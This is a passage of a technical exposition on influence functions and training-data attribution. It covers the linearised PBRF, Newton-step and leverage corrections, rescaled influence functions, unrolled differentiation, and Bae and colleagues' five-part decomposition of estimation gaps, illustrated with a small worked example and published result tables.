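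That interpretation matches the objective closely, since the divergence term penalises such changes in behaviour. The examples need not come from the model's training data, because the PBRF is defined for any example whose loss we can add to the objective. The paper standardises the scores within each layer before turning them into weights, so only their relative sizes matter. It evaluates the method by how well it steers the model on toxicity, truthfulness and the induction of chosen concepts, and reports better steering than earlier methods that shift activations in a similar way. Scores that approximate the PBRF poorly could also produce good steering, so these results support the weighting scheme more than the accuracy of the estimates it uses.

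## Linearised targets: exact solutions, Newton steps and derivatives of a training run

Under the PBRF with λ = 0.2, removing the example with answer 6 changes θ₁ by −0.9, while the damped influence estimate is −0.75. No solver can close this gap, because it comes from the estimate's linear approximation. To measure solver error alone, an evaluator needs a target that uses the same approximation. Bae and colleagues built one by simplifying the PBRF so that its exact solution is the damped estimate.

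### The linearised PBRF

The linearised PBRF makes three changes to the original objective. It treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, replaces each loss inside the divergence with a quadratic, and replaces the removed example's loss with its tangent at θs.

Write δ for θ − θs. The linearised output on example i is then yᵢˢ + Jᵢδ, and the quadratic expansion of its loss is

Lᵢ(yᵢˢ) + ∇Lᵢ(yᵢˢ)ᵀ(y − yᵢˢ) + ½(y − yᵢˢ)ᵀHᵢ(y − yᵢˢ)

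The Bregman divergence subtracts the first two terms, which are the tangent, and leaves the third. Putting Jᵢδ in place of y − yᵢˢ and averaging over the examples gives ½δᵀGδ. Apart from a constant, the whole objective is

½δᵀGδ − ε∇ℓ(θs)ᵀδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖²

Its gradient is zero when (G + λI)δ = ε∇ℓ(θs), so the minimiser is

θs + ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(θs)

This is the damped influence estimate. For the answer-6 example, the objective in the first coordinate is 0.5δ² + 0.9δ + 0.1δ². Its derivative, 1.2δ + 0.9, is zero at δ = −0.75.

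Bae and colleagues leave the factor ½ in the quadratic expansion out of their printed definition, but their closed form is correct because they also omit the matching factor of 2 when they take the gradient. Someone who implemented the definition as printed would minimise δᵀGδ instead of ½δᵀGδ and get −0.9/2.2, or −0.41. A perfect solver would then appear to overestimate the effect by 83 percent. *Groups Don't Move as One* includes the ½ in its objective.

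Linearising also guarantees exactly one minimum for any example and any ε, because the linearised objective is a quadratic with curvature of at least λ in every direction. The PBRF objective of a deep network, by contrast, can lack a global minimum when ε = 1/N.

### Zero error by construction

An exact solver has zero error against the linearised PBRF. LiSSA's error is 0.12 after one step and 0.05 after two. The target depends only on the linear system, so these errors come entirely from the solver.

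For the same reason, a perfect score provides no evidence about the linear approximation. On the five-example model, the damped estimate falls short of the PBRF by a fraction ε/1.2, which is under 2 percent if the outlier loses a tenth of its weight and 17 percent if it loses all of it. The score against the linearised PBRF is perfect in both cases.

The target also determines which curvature matrix to use. When Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA with the full Hessian instead of G on a concrete-strength regression task, the average distance between its outputs and those of the linearised PBRF rose from 0.001 to 0.017. The distance varied across removed examples by more than this increase, so the size of the change is uncertain. Even an exact solve with the Hessian would have a nonzero error against this target, because it solves a different system.

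Nobody can compute the exact solution directly for a large network, so Bae and colleagues trained a copy of the network on the linearised objective for half as many epochs as the original run. Their measured solver error therefore includes any remaining distance between the trained copy and the exact solution. An evaluator can bound this distance by computing the residual (G + λI)δ − ε∇ℓ(θs) of the reference solution and dividing its norm by λ.

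### Keeping the removed example's curvature

At ε = 1/N, the removed example's loss cancels out of the PBRF objective, but its curvature remains in the linearised objective. G averages the curvature of all N examples, including the removed one, and the tangent that replaces the example's loss has no curvature to cancel it. The linearised objective therefore still penalises changes to the removed example's output, which makes the estimated change too small.

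We can correct this by expanding the removed example's loss to second order as well. If J and H without an index belong to that example, the system becomes

(G + λI − εJᵀHJ)δ = ε∇ℓ(θs)

Solving it amounts to one step of Newton's method, which minimises a function by moving to the minimum of its quadratic approximation. At ε = 1/N, the matrix contains only the curvature of the remaining examples and the damping. In the five-example model, its entry for the first coordinate is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the Newton step is −0.9. This equals the PBRF because the quadratic approximation is exact for a linear model with squared loss. In a deep network, the Newton step and the PBRF would still differ.

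For a model with one output, the Newton step is the ordinary estimate divided by 1 − h, where

h = εH · J(G + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ

Statisticians call h the leverage of the example, a measure of how strongly the example determines the model's prediction for it. Here h is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, and −0.75 divided by five sixths is −0.9.

In ordinary least squares the correction is exact. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) start from the classical identity that the error on an example is 1 − h times the error the model would have made without training on it. At the full-data optimum of the five-example model, every example has leverage h = 0.2, so the error on the answer-6 example is 4 with it in the training set and 5 without it. Dorseuil and colleagues use this gap to find examples that an attacker could recognise as training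 data. For deep networks they compute it only at the last layer, where both the influence estimate and the Newton step have closed forms.

Leverage also shows when the correction is worth making. In least squares with p independent features, the leverages of the N examples add up to p, so the average is p/N. An example of average leverage needs a correction of about 1 percent when there are a hundred examples per feature, but its true effect is twice the estimate when there are only two. Unlike a Newton step, Cui's formula for models in which p grows in proportion to N evaluates the remaining examples' Hessian at the retrained parameters, which are not available when taking a Newton step.

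A target that omits this curvature can rank estimators in the wrong order. Measured against the linearised PBRF, the Newton step of −0.9 has an error of 0.15 and the damped estimate has no error. Of the two, however, only the Newton step matches the PBRF, and it also matches retraining when the model is a converged least-squares fit.

### Rescaled influence functions

A Newton step for a group of examples requires a new matrix inverse for each group, and the result is no longer a sum of individual scores. As a compromise, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes computing the Newton step for each example separately and adding the steps up. A user can therefore still find the group with the largest predicted effect by sorting the examples. In logistic regression and similar models, each step is the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − h, so it requires no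 further matrix inversion.

They tested it on two-class logistic regression with a mild weight penalty. The inputs were mostly features from pretrained networks. The table orders the datasets by the number of training examples per feature.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Training examples | Examples per feature | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DogFish | dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 0.9 | 98.3% |
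| Enron | spam or not | 3,294 | 4,137 | 1.3 | 96.1% |
| ESC-50 | artificial or natural sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 3.1 | 83.0% |
| CatDog | cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 4.7 | 80.9% |
| AutoTruck | cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 4.7 | 92.7% |
| IMDB | positive or negative reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 78 | 87.7% |

On every dataset except IMDB, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training set, some random and some made up of similar examples. They refitted the model after each removal and compared the resulting changes in test predictions, test loss and training loss with the estimates. The ordinary influence estimates were typically too small. The rescaled estimates were close to the measured values in nearly every case and agreed with the full Newton step.

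Two further experiments support the leverage explanation. On random subsamples of IMDB, the two estimates were similar while examples far outnumbered features, but the ordinary estimate became less accurate as the sample shrank. On DogFish, the ordinary estimate became accurate only when Rubinstein and Hopkins applied a strong weight penalty, which lowers the leverage of every example.

These experiments use retraining as the reference, with a convex model trained to convergence. On an unconverged model, the Newton step is ambiguous. Rubinstein and Hopkins write it first with the summed gradient of the remaining examples and then with the gradient of the removed ones, which are equal and opposite at an optimum. At θs = 1.5 without damping, the first form gives −0.5 for the answer-6 example, which is the result of a warm start. The second gives −1.125, the value the PBRF approaches as λ goes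 to zero. An evaluator who applies the Newton step to a partly trained network therefore has to use the removed examples' gradient to keep the effect of longer training out of the estimate.

Rescaling can also change the order of the examples, because leverage varies. In least squares, the model's error on an example with a leverage of 0.9 is only a tenth of what it would be if the model were trained without that example. The influence estimate uses this smaller error, so it understates the effect of removal tenfold. Rubinstein and Hopkins used this weakness to describe data-poisoning attacks that influence-based detectors would miss. In one test, they added a mislabelled test image to the AutoTruck training set and predicted how removing it would change the model's output on the same image. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the real changes.

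The sum of individual Newton steps still omits interactions between examples. The table gives the changes in θ₁ from removing one or more of the four examples with answer 1, starting from the full-data optimum of 2 and without damping.

| Examples removed | Influence estimate | Rescaled estimate | Newton step for the group | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
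| 2 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.60 | +0.75 | +1.50 | +1.50 |
| 4 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +4.00 | +4.00 |

The rescaled estimate reproduces the sum of the leave-one-out effects, and Rubinstein and Hopkins bound its distance from the group's Newton step. The bound grows with the square of the group size k and with the overlap between different examples' gradients and curvatures. It holds for k up to (1 − h)/(2κ), where h is the largest leverage and κ measures the overlap in curvature between two examples. In the five-example model, h and κ are both 0.2, so the bound applies only to groups of one or two. In high dimensions, unrelated examples tend to be nearly perpendicular, which makes κ small and allows much larger groups. This is not true of near-duplicates, which users often want to remove together.

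### Linearised influence for a group

*Groups Don't Move as One* examines what the sum of individual estimates hides. For a group of m examples, the paper assigns each member a response point,

θs + εm(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θs)

which is m times that member's own estimated change, measured from θs. It proves that the linearised PBRF objective for the group equals the average curvature-weighted squared distance to these points, plus a constant. The group estimate is therefore their mean. If the group consists of the answer-6 example and one example with answer 1, and λ is again 0.2, the points lie at −1.5 and +0.17 from θs, and the estimated change is −0.67.

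A group whose members all have weak effects can have the same mean influence score as one whose members have strong effects that cancel. The paper measures the spread as half the variance of the members' influence scores for a given query. For random groups of 1 percent of the training data, the squared error of the group estimate relative to the PBRF tended to be larger when the spread was larger. This held for logistic regression on DogFish, a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The paper presents this as an empirical association, since the spread does not bound the error.

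To reduce the error, the paper accounts for the curvature that the linearised objective leaves out. It splits the removed group into clusters, estimates the parameter change for each cluster, and chooses a multiplier for each change by minimising the objective with the whole group's curvature subtracted. With one cluster, the method can only rescale the original estimate, which is enough in a model with one active parameter. For all four examples with answer 1 and λ = 0.2, the linearised estimate is +0.33, and a multiplier of 3 gives the PBRF value of +1. With two clusters, the method can also change the direction of the estimate.

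The experiments used 100 random groups and 100 queries per model and measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. Unlike a correlation, this form of R² falls when predictions are in the right order but on the wrong scale. One multiplier improved R² on all three models. Using two clusters instead of one raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 on DogFish with 30 percent of the data removed, from 0.993 to 0.995 on MNIST with 10 percent removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent removed. Clustering by ordinary distance between gradients worked about as well as the curvature-weighted version and cut clustering time from 59 seconds to 0.3 seconds in a test on MNIST.

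The reference values came from numerically minimising the nonlinear PBRF for each group, so the gains show that the correction reduces the linearisation error. The experiments did not compare the estimates with retraining, and a better match to the PBRF does not guarantee a better match to retraining.

### Differentiating the training run

All of these estimates depend only on an objective and the final parameters, so they give the same answer whether the model saw an example first or last. The unrolled derivative instead linearises the training run. We treat the run as a function from an example's weight to the final parameters and differentiate it with the initialisation and batches fixed.

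Suppose that step t updates θₜ using a batch of B examples with learning rate ηₜ, and give the chosen example the weight 1 − Nε in every batch that contains it. Let rₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to ε at ε = 0. It starts at zero and follows the rule

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)rₜ + ηₜ(N/B)∇ℓ(θₜ)

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss, and the last term appears only when the batch contains the example. This term records the direct effect of weakening one update. The first term carries earlier changes forward, shrinking them where the loss curves upwards and enlarging them where it curves downwards. Mlodozeniec and colleagues print the weight as 1 − ε, which makes r smaller by a factor of N, so anyone implementing their version has to adjust the scale.

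In the single-pass run on the five-example model, each step moves θ₁ halfway to the current answer. If the answer-6 example comes last, θ₁ is 0.94 before that step, and weakening the step contributes 0.5 · (0.94 − 6) = −2.53. If it comes first, the contribution is 0.5 · (0 − 6) = −3, which each of the four later steps halves, leaving −0.19. Retraining gives the same values. In a linear model with squared loss, the prediction is exact when training uses the example only once, because the final parameters are then a linear function of its weight.

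Repeated use of an example breaks this linearity. Under gradient flow, the rule for the first parameter becomes dr/dt = −r + (θ₁ − 6). Starting from 0, θ₁ follows 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ), and the solution after a training time T is

r(T) = −4(1 − e⁻ᵀ) − 2Te⁻ᵀ

At T = ln 4, when θ₁ reaches 1.5, r is −3.69, so the predicted effect of removal is 0.2 · (−3.69) = −0.74. Retraining for the same time gives −0.83. The two differ because removing the example also weakens the pull on θ₁ in every later step, and a derivative at ε = 0 does not include that change in curvature. TracIn's error would be much larger, because it ignores the carried-forward term and would add up the weakened updates to −1.41.

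The example with answer 1 shows how the training path affects an example's influence. This example pushes θ₁ up during the first half of training, when θ₁ is below 1, and down during the second half. The two effects nearly cancel, so the unrolled derivative predicts a change of only +0.011 from removing the example, and retraining gives +0.008. The PBRF gives +0.1 because it uses only the gradient at the end of training. As a result, the outlier's effect is about 107 times as large as the ordinary example's under retraining, 65 times under the unrolled derivative and nine times under the PBRF.

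### The cost of unrolling, SOURCE and MAGIC

An evaluator can compute r alongside the parameters, using one Hessian-vector product per step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the memory this requires does not grow with the length of training. But each forward calculation covers only one example or group, so scoring every example in a large dataset would require a separate pass for each. A backward calculation starts from the query's gradient and works back to the first step. One pass covers all training examples, but only for one query, and it needs the parameters from every step, which the evaluator has to store or recompute.

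SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduces this cost by dividing the run into a few segments. It assumes that the curvature and the average gradients stay constant within each segment. A segment of training time T with Hessian H and average gradient g then contributes

H⁻¹(I − e^(−TH))g

and later segments shrink this contribution as before. The cost grows with the number of segments instead of the number of steps. On the five-example model, one segment gives −0.76 and two give −0.744, compared with −0.739 for the exact derivative. In a direction with curvature h, the formula multiplies the gradient by (1 − e^(−hT))/h, where a damped estimate uses 1/(h + λ). Both factors stay finite as h goes to zero, but SOURCE takes the limit from the length of training, while damping requires someone to choose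 λ.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiate backwards through the actual run, which avoids the segment approximation. They describe the resulting attributions as near-optimal. This claim concerns one fixed run, where the original and retrained models share the same initialisation and batches. Without seed noise, a perfect estimator could reach a linear datamodeling score of 1, so these scores can't be compared with scores from independently seeded models.

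An exact derivative can be correct for a tiny change in an example's weight but still useless for predicting the effect of removing the example. In a direction where the loss curves downwards, the factor I − ηH exceeds 1 and compounds with every step, producing the exponential separation that Schioppa and colleagues measured. Evaluators therefore still have to compare unrolled estimates with real retraining.

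Mlodozeniec and colleagues made such a comparison on the concrete-strength data. When they removed a fixed subset, shifting the original models by the unrolled derivative brought them closer to the retrained models, both in average predictions and in the Wasserstein distance between distributions. They judge that unrolling tends to work better than influence functions but requires more computation.

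### Influence functions as the limit of long training

As training continues, the effects of early steps fade and the unrolled derivative comes to depend on the region around the final minimum. The table shows the predicted and actual effects of removing the answer-6 example for increasingly long runs. The influence estimates have no damping and use the gradient at the end of each run.

| Training time | Unrolled derivative | Influence estimate | Retraining for the same time |
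|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.65 | −0.95 | −0.71 |
| ln 4 | −0.74 | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| 3 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.99 |
| 10 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −1.00 |

The first two columns of values converge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that this also happens for losses that need not be convex or have a unique minimum. If stochastic gradient descent approaches local minima, the unrolled derivative approaches H⁺∇ℓ, where the pseudoinverse H⁺ inverts H in the directions that have curvature and maps the flat ones to zero. A further component that can depend on the history of the run may remain in the flat directions.

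The theorem rests on the following conditions:

- The gradients and Hessians are bounded and vary smoothly, and the parameters and their derivative stay bounded during training.
- The learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.
- At the minima, the removed example's gradient has no component in a flat direction.
- The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minima do not come arbitrarily close to zero.
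- Near the minima, gradient flow converges quickly enough that its distance from its end point, added up over time, stays finite.

If the third condition fails, each use of the example adds to the derivative in a direction where nothing shrinks it, and the total grows without limit. The condition holds for linear models with a squared or logistic loss, where a flat direction leaves the output on every training example unchanged. For generalised linear models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that the component in the flat directions is zero, so the unrolled derivative converges exactly to the influence formula. They expect the derivative to diverge if training approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction.

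In a test of the result on the concrete-strength data, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with small learning rates. The query's gradient had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the part that influence functions omit hardly affected the predictions.

A second theorem gives the same formula without following a training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues model the final parameters as a random draw that favours lower losses, more strongly at lower temperatures. They look for the small parameter shift that best turns the distribution for the original loss into the one for the reweighted loss. As the temperature falls to zero, shifts that equal the influence formula at the global minima are the best to leading order in ε. Among other conditions, the removed example's loss must be the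 same at all of those minima.

Both theorems give influence functions a meaning for models with many minima, but neither covers the estimate in common use, which adds damping, replaces H with G and starts from a network that has not converged. They also describe small changes in an example's weight, and removing the example completely can have a very different effect. The sixth example has input (0, 1) and answer 0. If θ₂ starts at 3 and the training time is 6, the unrolled derivative predicts that removing this example raises the final value of θ₂ by 1.10, while retraining raises it by 1.90. After a time of 60, the prediction is 0.001 and the true change is 3.00. This is because long enough training takes θ₂ to zero if the example has any positive weight, so the derivative also goes to zero, whereas θ₂ stays at 3 if the example is removed.

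## How far apart the targets lie: the five-part decomposition

The targets described so far form a chain that starts with retraining from the original initialisation and ends with the estimate that a solver returns. Bae and colleagues computed six solutions along this chain for the same removed examples and measured the distance between each neighbouring pair to find where influence estimates depart from retraining.

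| Step | From | To | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Cold start | Warm start | The starting parameters |
| Proximity gap | Warm start | Proximal response | A penalty on distance from θs comes in |
| Non-convergence gap | Proximal response | PBRF | The Bregman divergence takes the place of the training loss |
| Linearisation error | PBRF | Linearised PBRF | Outputs become linear and losses quadratic |
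| Solver error | Linearised PBRF | LiSSA estimate | LiSSA takes the place of direct optimisation |

They call the first three steps gaps because these separate correct answers to different questions. Only the last two count as errors.

### The experiment

Bae and colleagues trained each base network for K epochs on all the data to get θs. They then drew 20 training examples at random and computed all six solutions for removing each one. The cold start ran for K + K/2 epochs and reused the base run's batch order for the first K. The warm start, the proximal response and both versions of the PBRF ran for K/2 epochs from θs, the last two at a tenth of the base learning rate. K was 1,000 for the fully connected networks and the autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it), 200 for the convolutional networks and 10 for a two-layer transformer language model. The damping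 λ was 0.01 for the transformer and 0.001 for the other networks. LiSSA used the Gauss-Newton Hessian, ran for 5,000 or 10,000 steps and was averaged over five repeats.

The distance between two solutions θ and θ′ is the average distance between their outputs on the training set:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(θ, xᵢ) − f(θ′, xᵢ)‖

For classifiers, the outputs are logits. The table gives averages over the 20 removals. The fully connected and convolutional networks used a tenth of either MNIST or FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), and the autoencoder used all of MNIST. Concrete and Energy are regression tasks, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text.

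| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression, Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, Energy | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
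| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
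| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.668 | 6.520 | 5.032 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 7.530 | 5.956 | 2.864 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 8.410 | 6.279 | 6.031 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For logistic regression with a weight penalty, all six solutions agree to three decimals, as the theory of strongly convex models predicts. In the neural networks, the three gaps are far larger than the two errors, except for AlexNet on MNIST, where the proximity gap is smaller than the solver error. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence estimators mostly approximate a different quantity from the effect of retraining, and that they approximate it accurately.

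The distances in different rows are not on a common scale. The transformer has one logit for each word in its vocabulary, which for Penn Treebank is usually 10,000 words. If that holds here, its distance of 57.9 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.6 per logit, whereas LeNet's 7.4 on MNIST, which has ten classes, corresponds to about 2.4. The transformer still stands out when distances are compared within each row, because its linearisation error is about a sixth of its proximity gap.

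Some averages may also come from very uneven distributions. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the warm-start gap is 0.208 with a published spread of 0.732. If the spread is the standard deviation over removals, a gap of about 3.4 for one removal and near 0.04 for each of nineteen others would produce both figures.

### Why the parts do not add up to the total

By the triangle inequality, the average distance between the LiSSA estimate and the PBRF is at most the sum of the table's last two columns. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, that sum is 0.073.

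The claim about what separates the estimate from retraining is less well supported. Bae and colleagues point out that the sum of the steps bounds the total distance, but they did not report the total, and steps in opposite directions can cancel. In the five-example model, removing the answer-6 example with λ = 0.2 changes θ₁ by −0.5 under a warm start to convergence, −0.4 under the proximal response, −0.9 under the PBRF and −0.75 under the exact damped estimate. The steps between these values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.15, which add up to 0.75, but the first and last values differ by only 0.25. The proportions change with λ.

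| λ | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Sum of the steps | Warm start to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

With λ = 1, the estimate almost equals the warm-start result, although the steps between them add up to twelve times the direct distance. They agree by coincidence, because heavy damping shrinks the estimate to the size of the warm-start result, which mixes the removal effect with drift.

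The five steps in the published table determine only a range for the total distance from cold start to the LiSSA estimate. The total is at least the largest step minus the sum of the other four, and at most the sum of all five. For AlexNet on MNIST the range is 13.27 to 13.54, so the warm-start gap accounts for nearly all of the distance. For the fully connected network on FashionMNIST the range is 2.17 to 3.77. For the other twelve networks the lower limit is zero, and the transformer's total could be anywhere from 0 to 158.7.

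The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. If we introduce the Bregman divergence before the distance penalty in the five-example model with λ = 0.2, the first change moves the result from −0.5 to −1.125 and the second moves it to −0.9. The non-convergence gap is then 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the proximity gap is 0.225 instead of 0.1. Neither order is more correct, so a statement such as "the proximity gap contributes a third" has meaning only for a particular order.

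### Unfinished training and batch noise

Bae and colleagues ran each optimisation for a fixed number of epochs, which can shift distance from one column of the table to another. The base run of the five-example model lasted a time of ln 4, so K/2 epochs correspond to ln 2. The table compares the steps after full convergence with those under the published schedule, which uses the lower learning rate for both versions of the PBRF. The solver is exact in both cases.

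| Step | All runs converged | Published schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 0 | 0.48 |
| Proximity gap | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Non-convergence gap | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Linearisation error | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| Solver error | 0 | 0.69 |

The linearisation error is almost zero because neither version of the PBRF has had time to move far from θs, where they agree. The shortfall is then counted as solver error, even though the solver is perfect. As before, the short base run exaggerates the effect. In the real networks the solver error is small, so the unfinished runs cannot be far from LiSSA's answer, but both may have stopped short in the same directions.

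Batch noise may have enlarged the gaps. The non-convergence gap, between the proximal response and the PBRF, includes most of the noise as well as the drift from longer training, because the PBRF is much less noisy than ordinary training. The warm-start gap also includes noise, because the shared batch order covered only the first K epochs of the cold start. Fixing the order throughout would help only partly. Schioppa and colleagues fixed the batches and the random numbers used for dropout, and their runs still separated exponentially. A useful control would be to repeat the warm start on the full dataset with two batch orders and measure the distance between the results. If that distance were about 5 for ResNet-20, the gaps in that row would mostly reflect noise.

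Small errors should also be compared with the size of the response being predicted. Removing one example from thousands barely changes a network, so a prediction of no change at all would also lie close to the PBRF. Its error would equal the distance from θs to the PBRF solution, which the decomposition does not include. A linearisation error of 0.0004 would be excellent if that distance were 0.1 but poor if it were 0.001.

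Because the distance is measured on training outputs, it can be large even when the loss barely changes. In a two-class problem, raising the margin between the correct and the wrong logit from 10 to 15 is a large change in outputs, but it lowers the loss only from about 0.00005 to 0.0000003. Longer training can therefore produce large gaps without changing any predicted class. The measure can also miss differences that matter. In the five-example model, the parameters (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 3) have a distance of zero because they agree on every training input, but their predictions on the input (1, 1) differ by 3.

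### Agreement on test loss

A second set of measurements avoids several of these problems. Bae and colleagues predicted how each removal would change the loss on randomly chosen test examples, then correlated the predictions with the changes under each of three targets. A prediction of no change could not score well by this measure. For logistic regression, the Pearson correlation with leave-one-out retraining was 0.999 and the Spearman correlation was 0.987. The next table gives the results for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, with the Pearson correlation first in each cell, then the Spearman.

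| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The LiSSA estimates agree with the PBRF much better than with either kind of retraining, which is the study's strongest evidence that they track the PBRF on queries that users care about. For LeNet and VGG13, the rank correlation with the PBRF is lower than the Pearson correlation. LeNet's Pearson correlation of 0.93 and rank correlation of 0.52 suggest that the estimates matched a few large effects but put many of the smaller ones in the wrong order, which would matter to anyone who wants a full ranking.

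Correlations computed from only twenty removals are imprecise. If the true correlation were zero, about 95 percent of samples of this size would give a value between −0.44 and 0.44. Five of the twenty retraining correlations in the table fall outside this range, but two of those are negative, so they do not show a consistent relation. LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 with the PBRF has a 95 percent interval from about 0.10 to 0.78. This overlaps heavily with the interval for the same network's warm-start value of 0.25, so the rank correlations alone can't establish that LeNet's estimates follow the PBRF more closely than they follow a warm start.

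The retraining values are unstable even within the paper. A second table repeats the row for a fully connected network on MNIST, with the same warm-start correlations as before. But the Pearson correlation with cold start is −0.10 instead of −0.55, and the rank correlation with the PBRF is 0.91 instead of 0.99. Bae and colleagues do not explain the difference. The main contrast between the PBRF and retraining still holds, as it does in the table's other rows. On Concrete, Energy and FashionMNIST, the correlations with the PBRF lie between 0.90 and 0.97, and those with retraining lie between −0.11 and 0.16.

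The estimates may still predict the average effect of retraining, even though their correlation with retraining is near zero. Each removal had only one retraining run, so seed noise limited how well any estimator could score. In the Concrete experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, averaging over seeds raised the correlation from near zero to high. That experiment used the unrolled derivative and a different network, so its result does not transfer directly. It does make noise a serious alternative to the explanation that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining.

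### Two-stage retraining

Two-stage retraining tests these explanations more directly, because it keeps the real training loss and subtracts the effect of longer training. Bae and colleagues reported two-stage results for four fully connected networks. The table again lists Pearson and then Spearman correlations with the influence estimates. The warm-start and PBRF columns match the paper's results for estimates that use the full Hessian instead of G, so the two-stage column presumably uses those estimates too.

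| Data | Warm start | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.92 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.83 |
| MNIST | 0.21 / −0.14 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.88 |

Every two-stage correlation is higher than its warm-start counterpart and lower than its PBRF counterpart. On Energy, the two-stage Pearson correlation is almost as high as the PBRF's. Influence estimates for these small networks therefore contain information about what happens when training continues without an example, much of which the plain warm-start comparison doesn't show.

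The effect of longer training from the warm start must have varied, because a constant shift would not have improved the correlation. It varied either between removals, as it would if the runs used different batch orders, or between the test examples in the comparison. If it varied between removals, part of the apparent non-convergence gap is noise that a paired baseline can cancel.

These results are for a short continuation of training from θs. Measurements by Schioppa and colleagues suggest a longer second stage would agree less well. Two-stage retraining also starts from parameters that the removed example has already influenced, so a high correlation here is not evidence about a model that never saw the example.

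### What changes the size of each step

Bae and colleagues varied one factor at a time in a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on a tenth of MNIST for 1,000 epochs.

| Factor | Values | Effect of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the hidden layers | 16 to 8,192 units | Linearisation error falls |
| Depth | 1 to 15 layers | No strong relationship with any step |
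| Training time | 100 to 9,000 epochs | Non-convergence gap falls |
| Weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.5 | All five steps shrink overall |
| Damping | 0.000001 to 0.5 | Solver and linearisation errors fall, proximity gap rises |
| Training data removed | 0.1 to 0.9 | Linearisation error rises sharply, warm-start gap rises |

Most of these trends follow from the definitions. Wide networks behave more like linear models, and longer training brings the gradient at θs closer to zero, so the proximal response and the PBRF differ less. Weight decay makes the objective closer to strongly convex. The result for depth is more surprising, since Basu and colleagues had found that influence estimates agreed less with retraining in deeper networks. The two findings are compatible if depth mainly affects noise or the choice of test image, but they could also differ because the experiments used different data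 and training schedules.

Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA gave more accurate influence estimates than conjugate gradient. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each algorithm. LiSSA's apparent advantage therefore came from a different target rather than a better solver, which a comparison at equal λ would have revealed.

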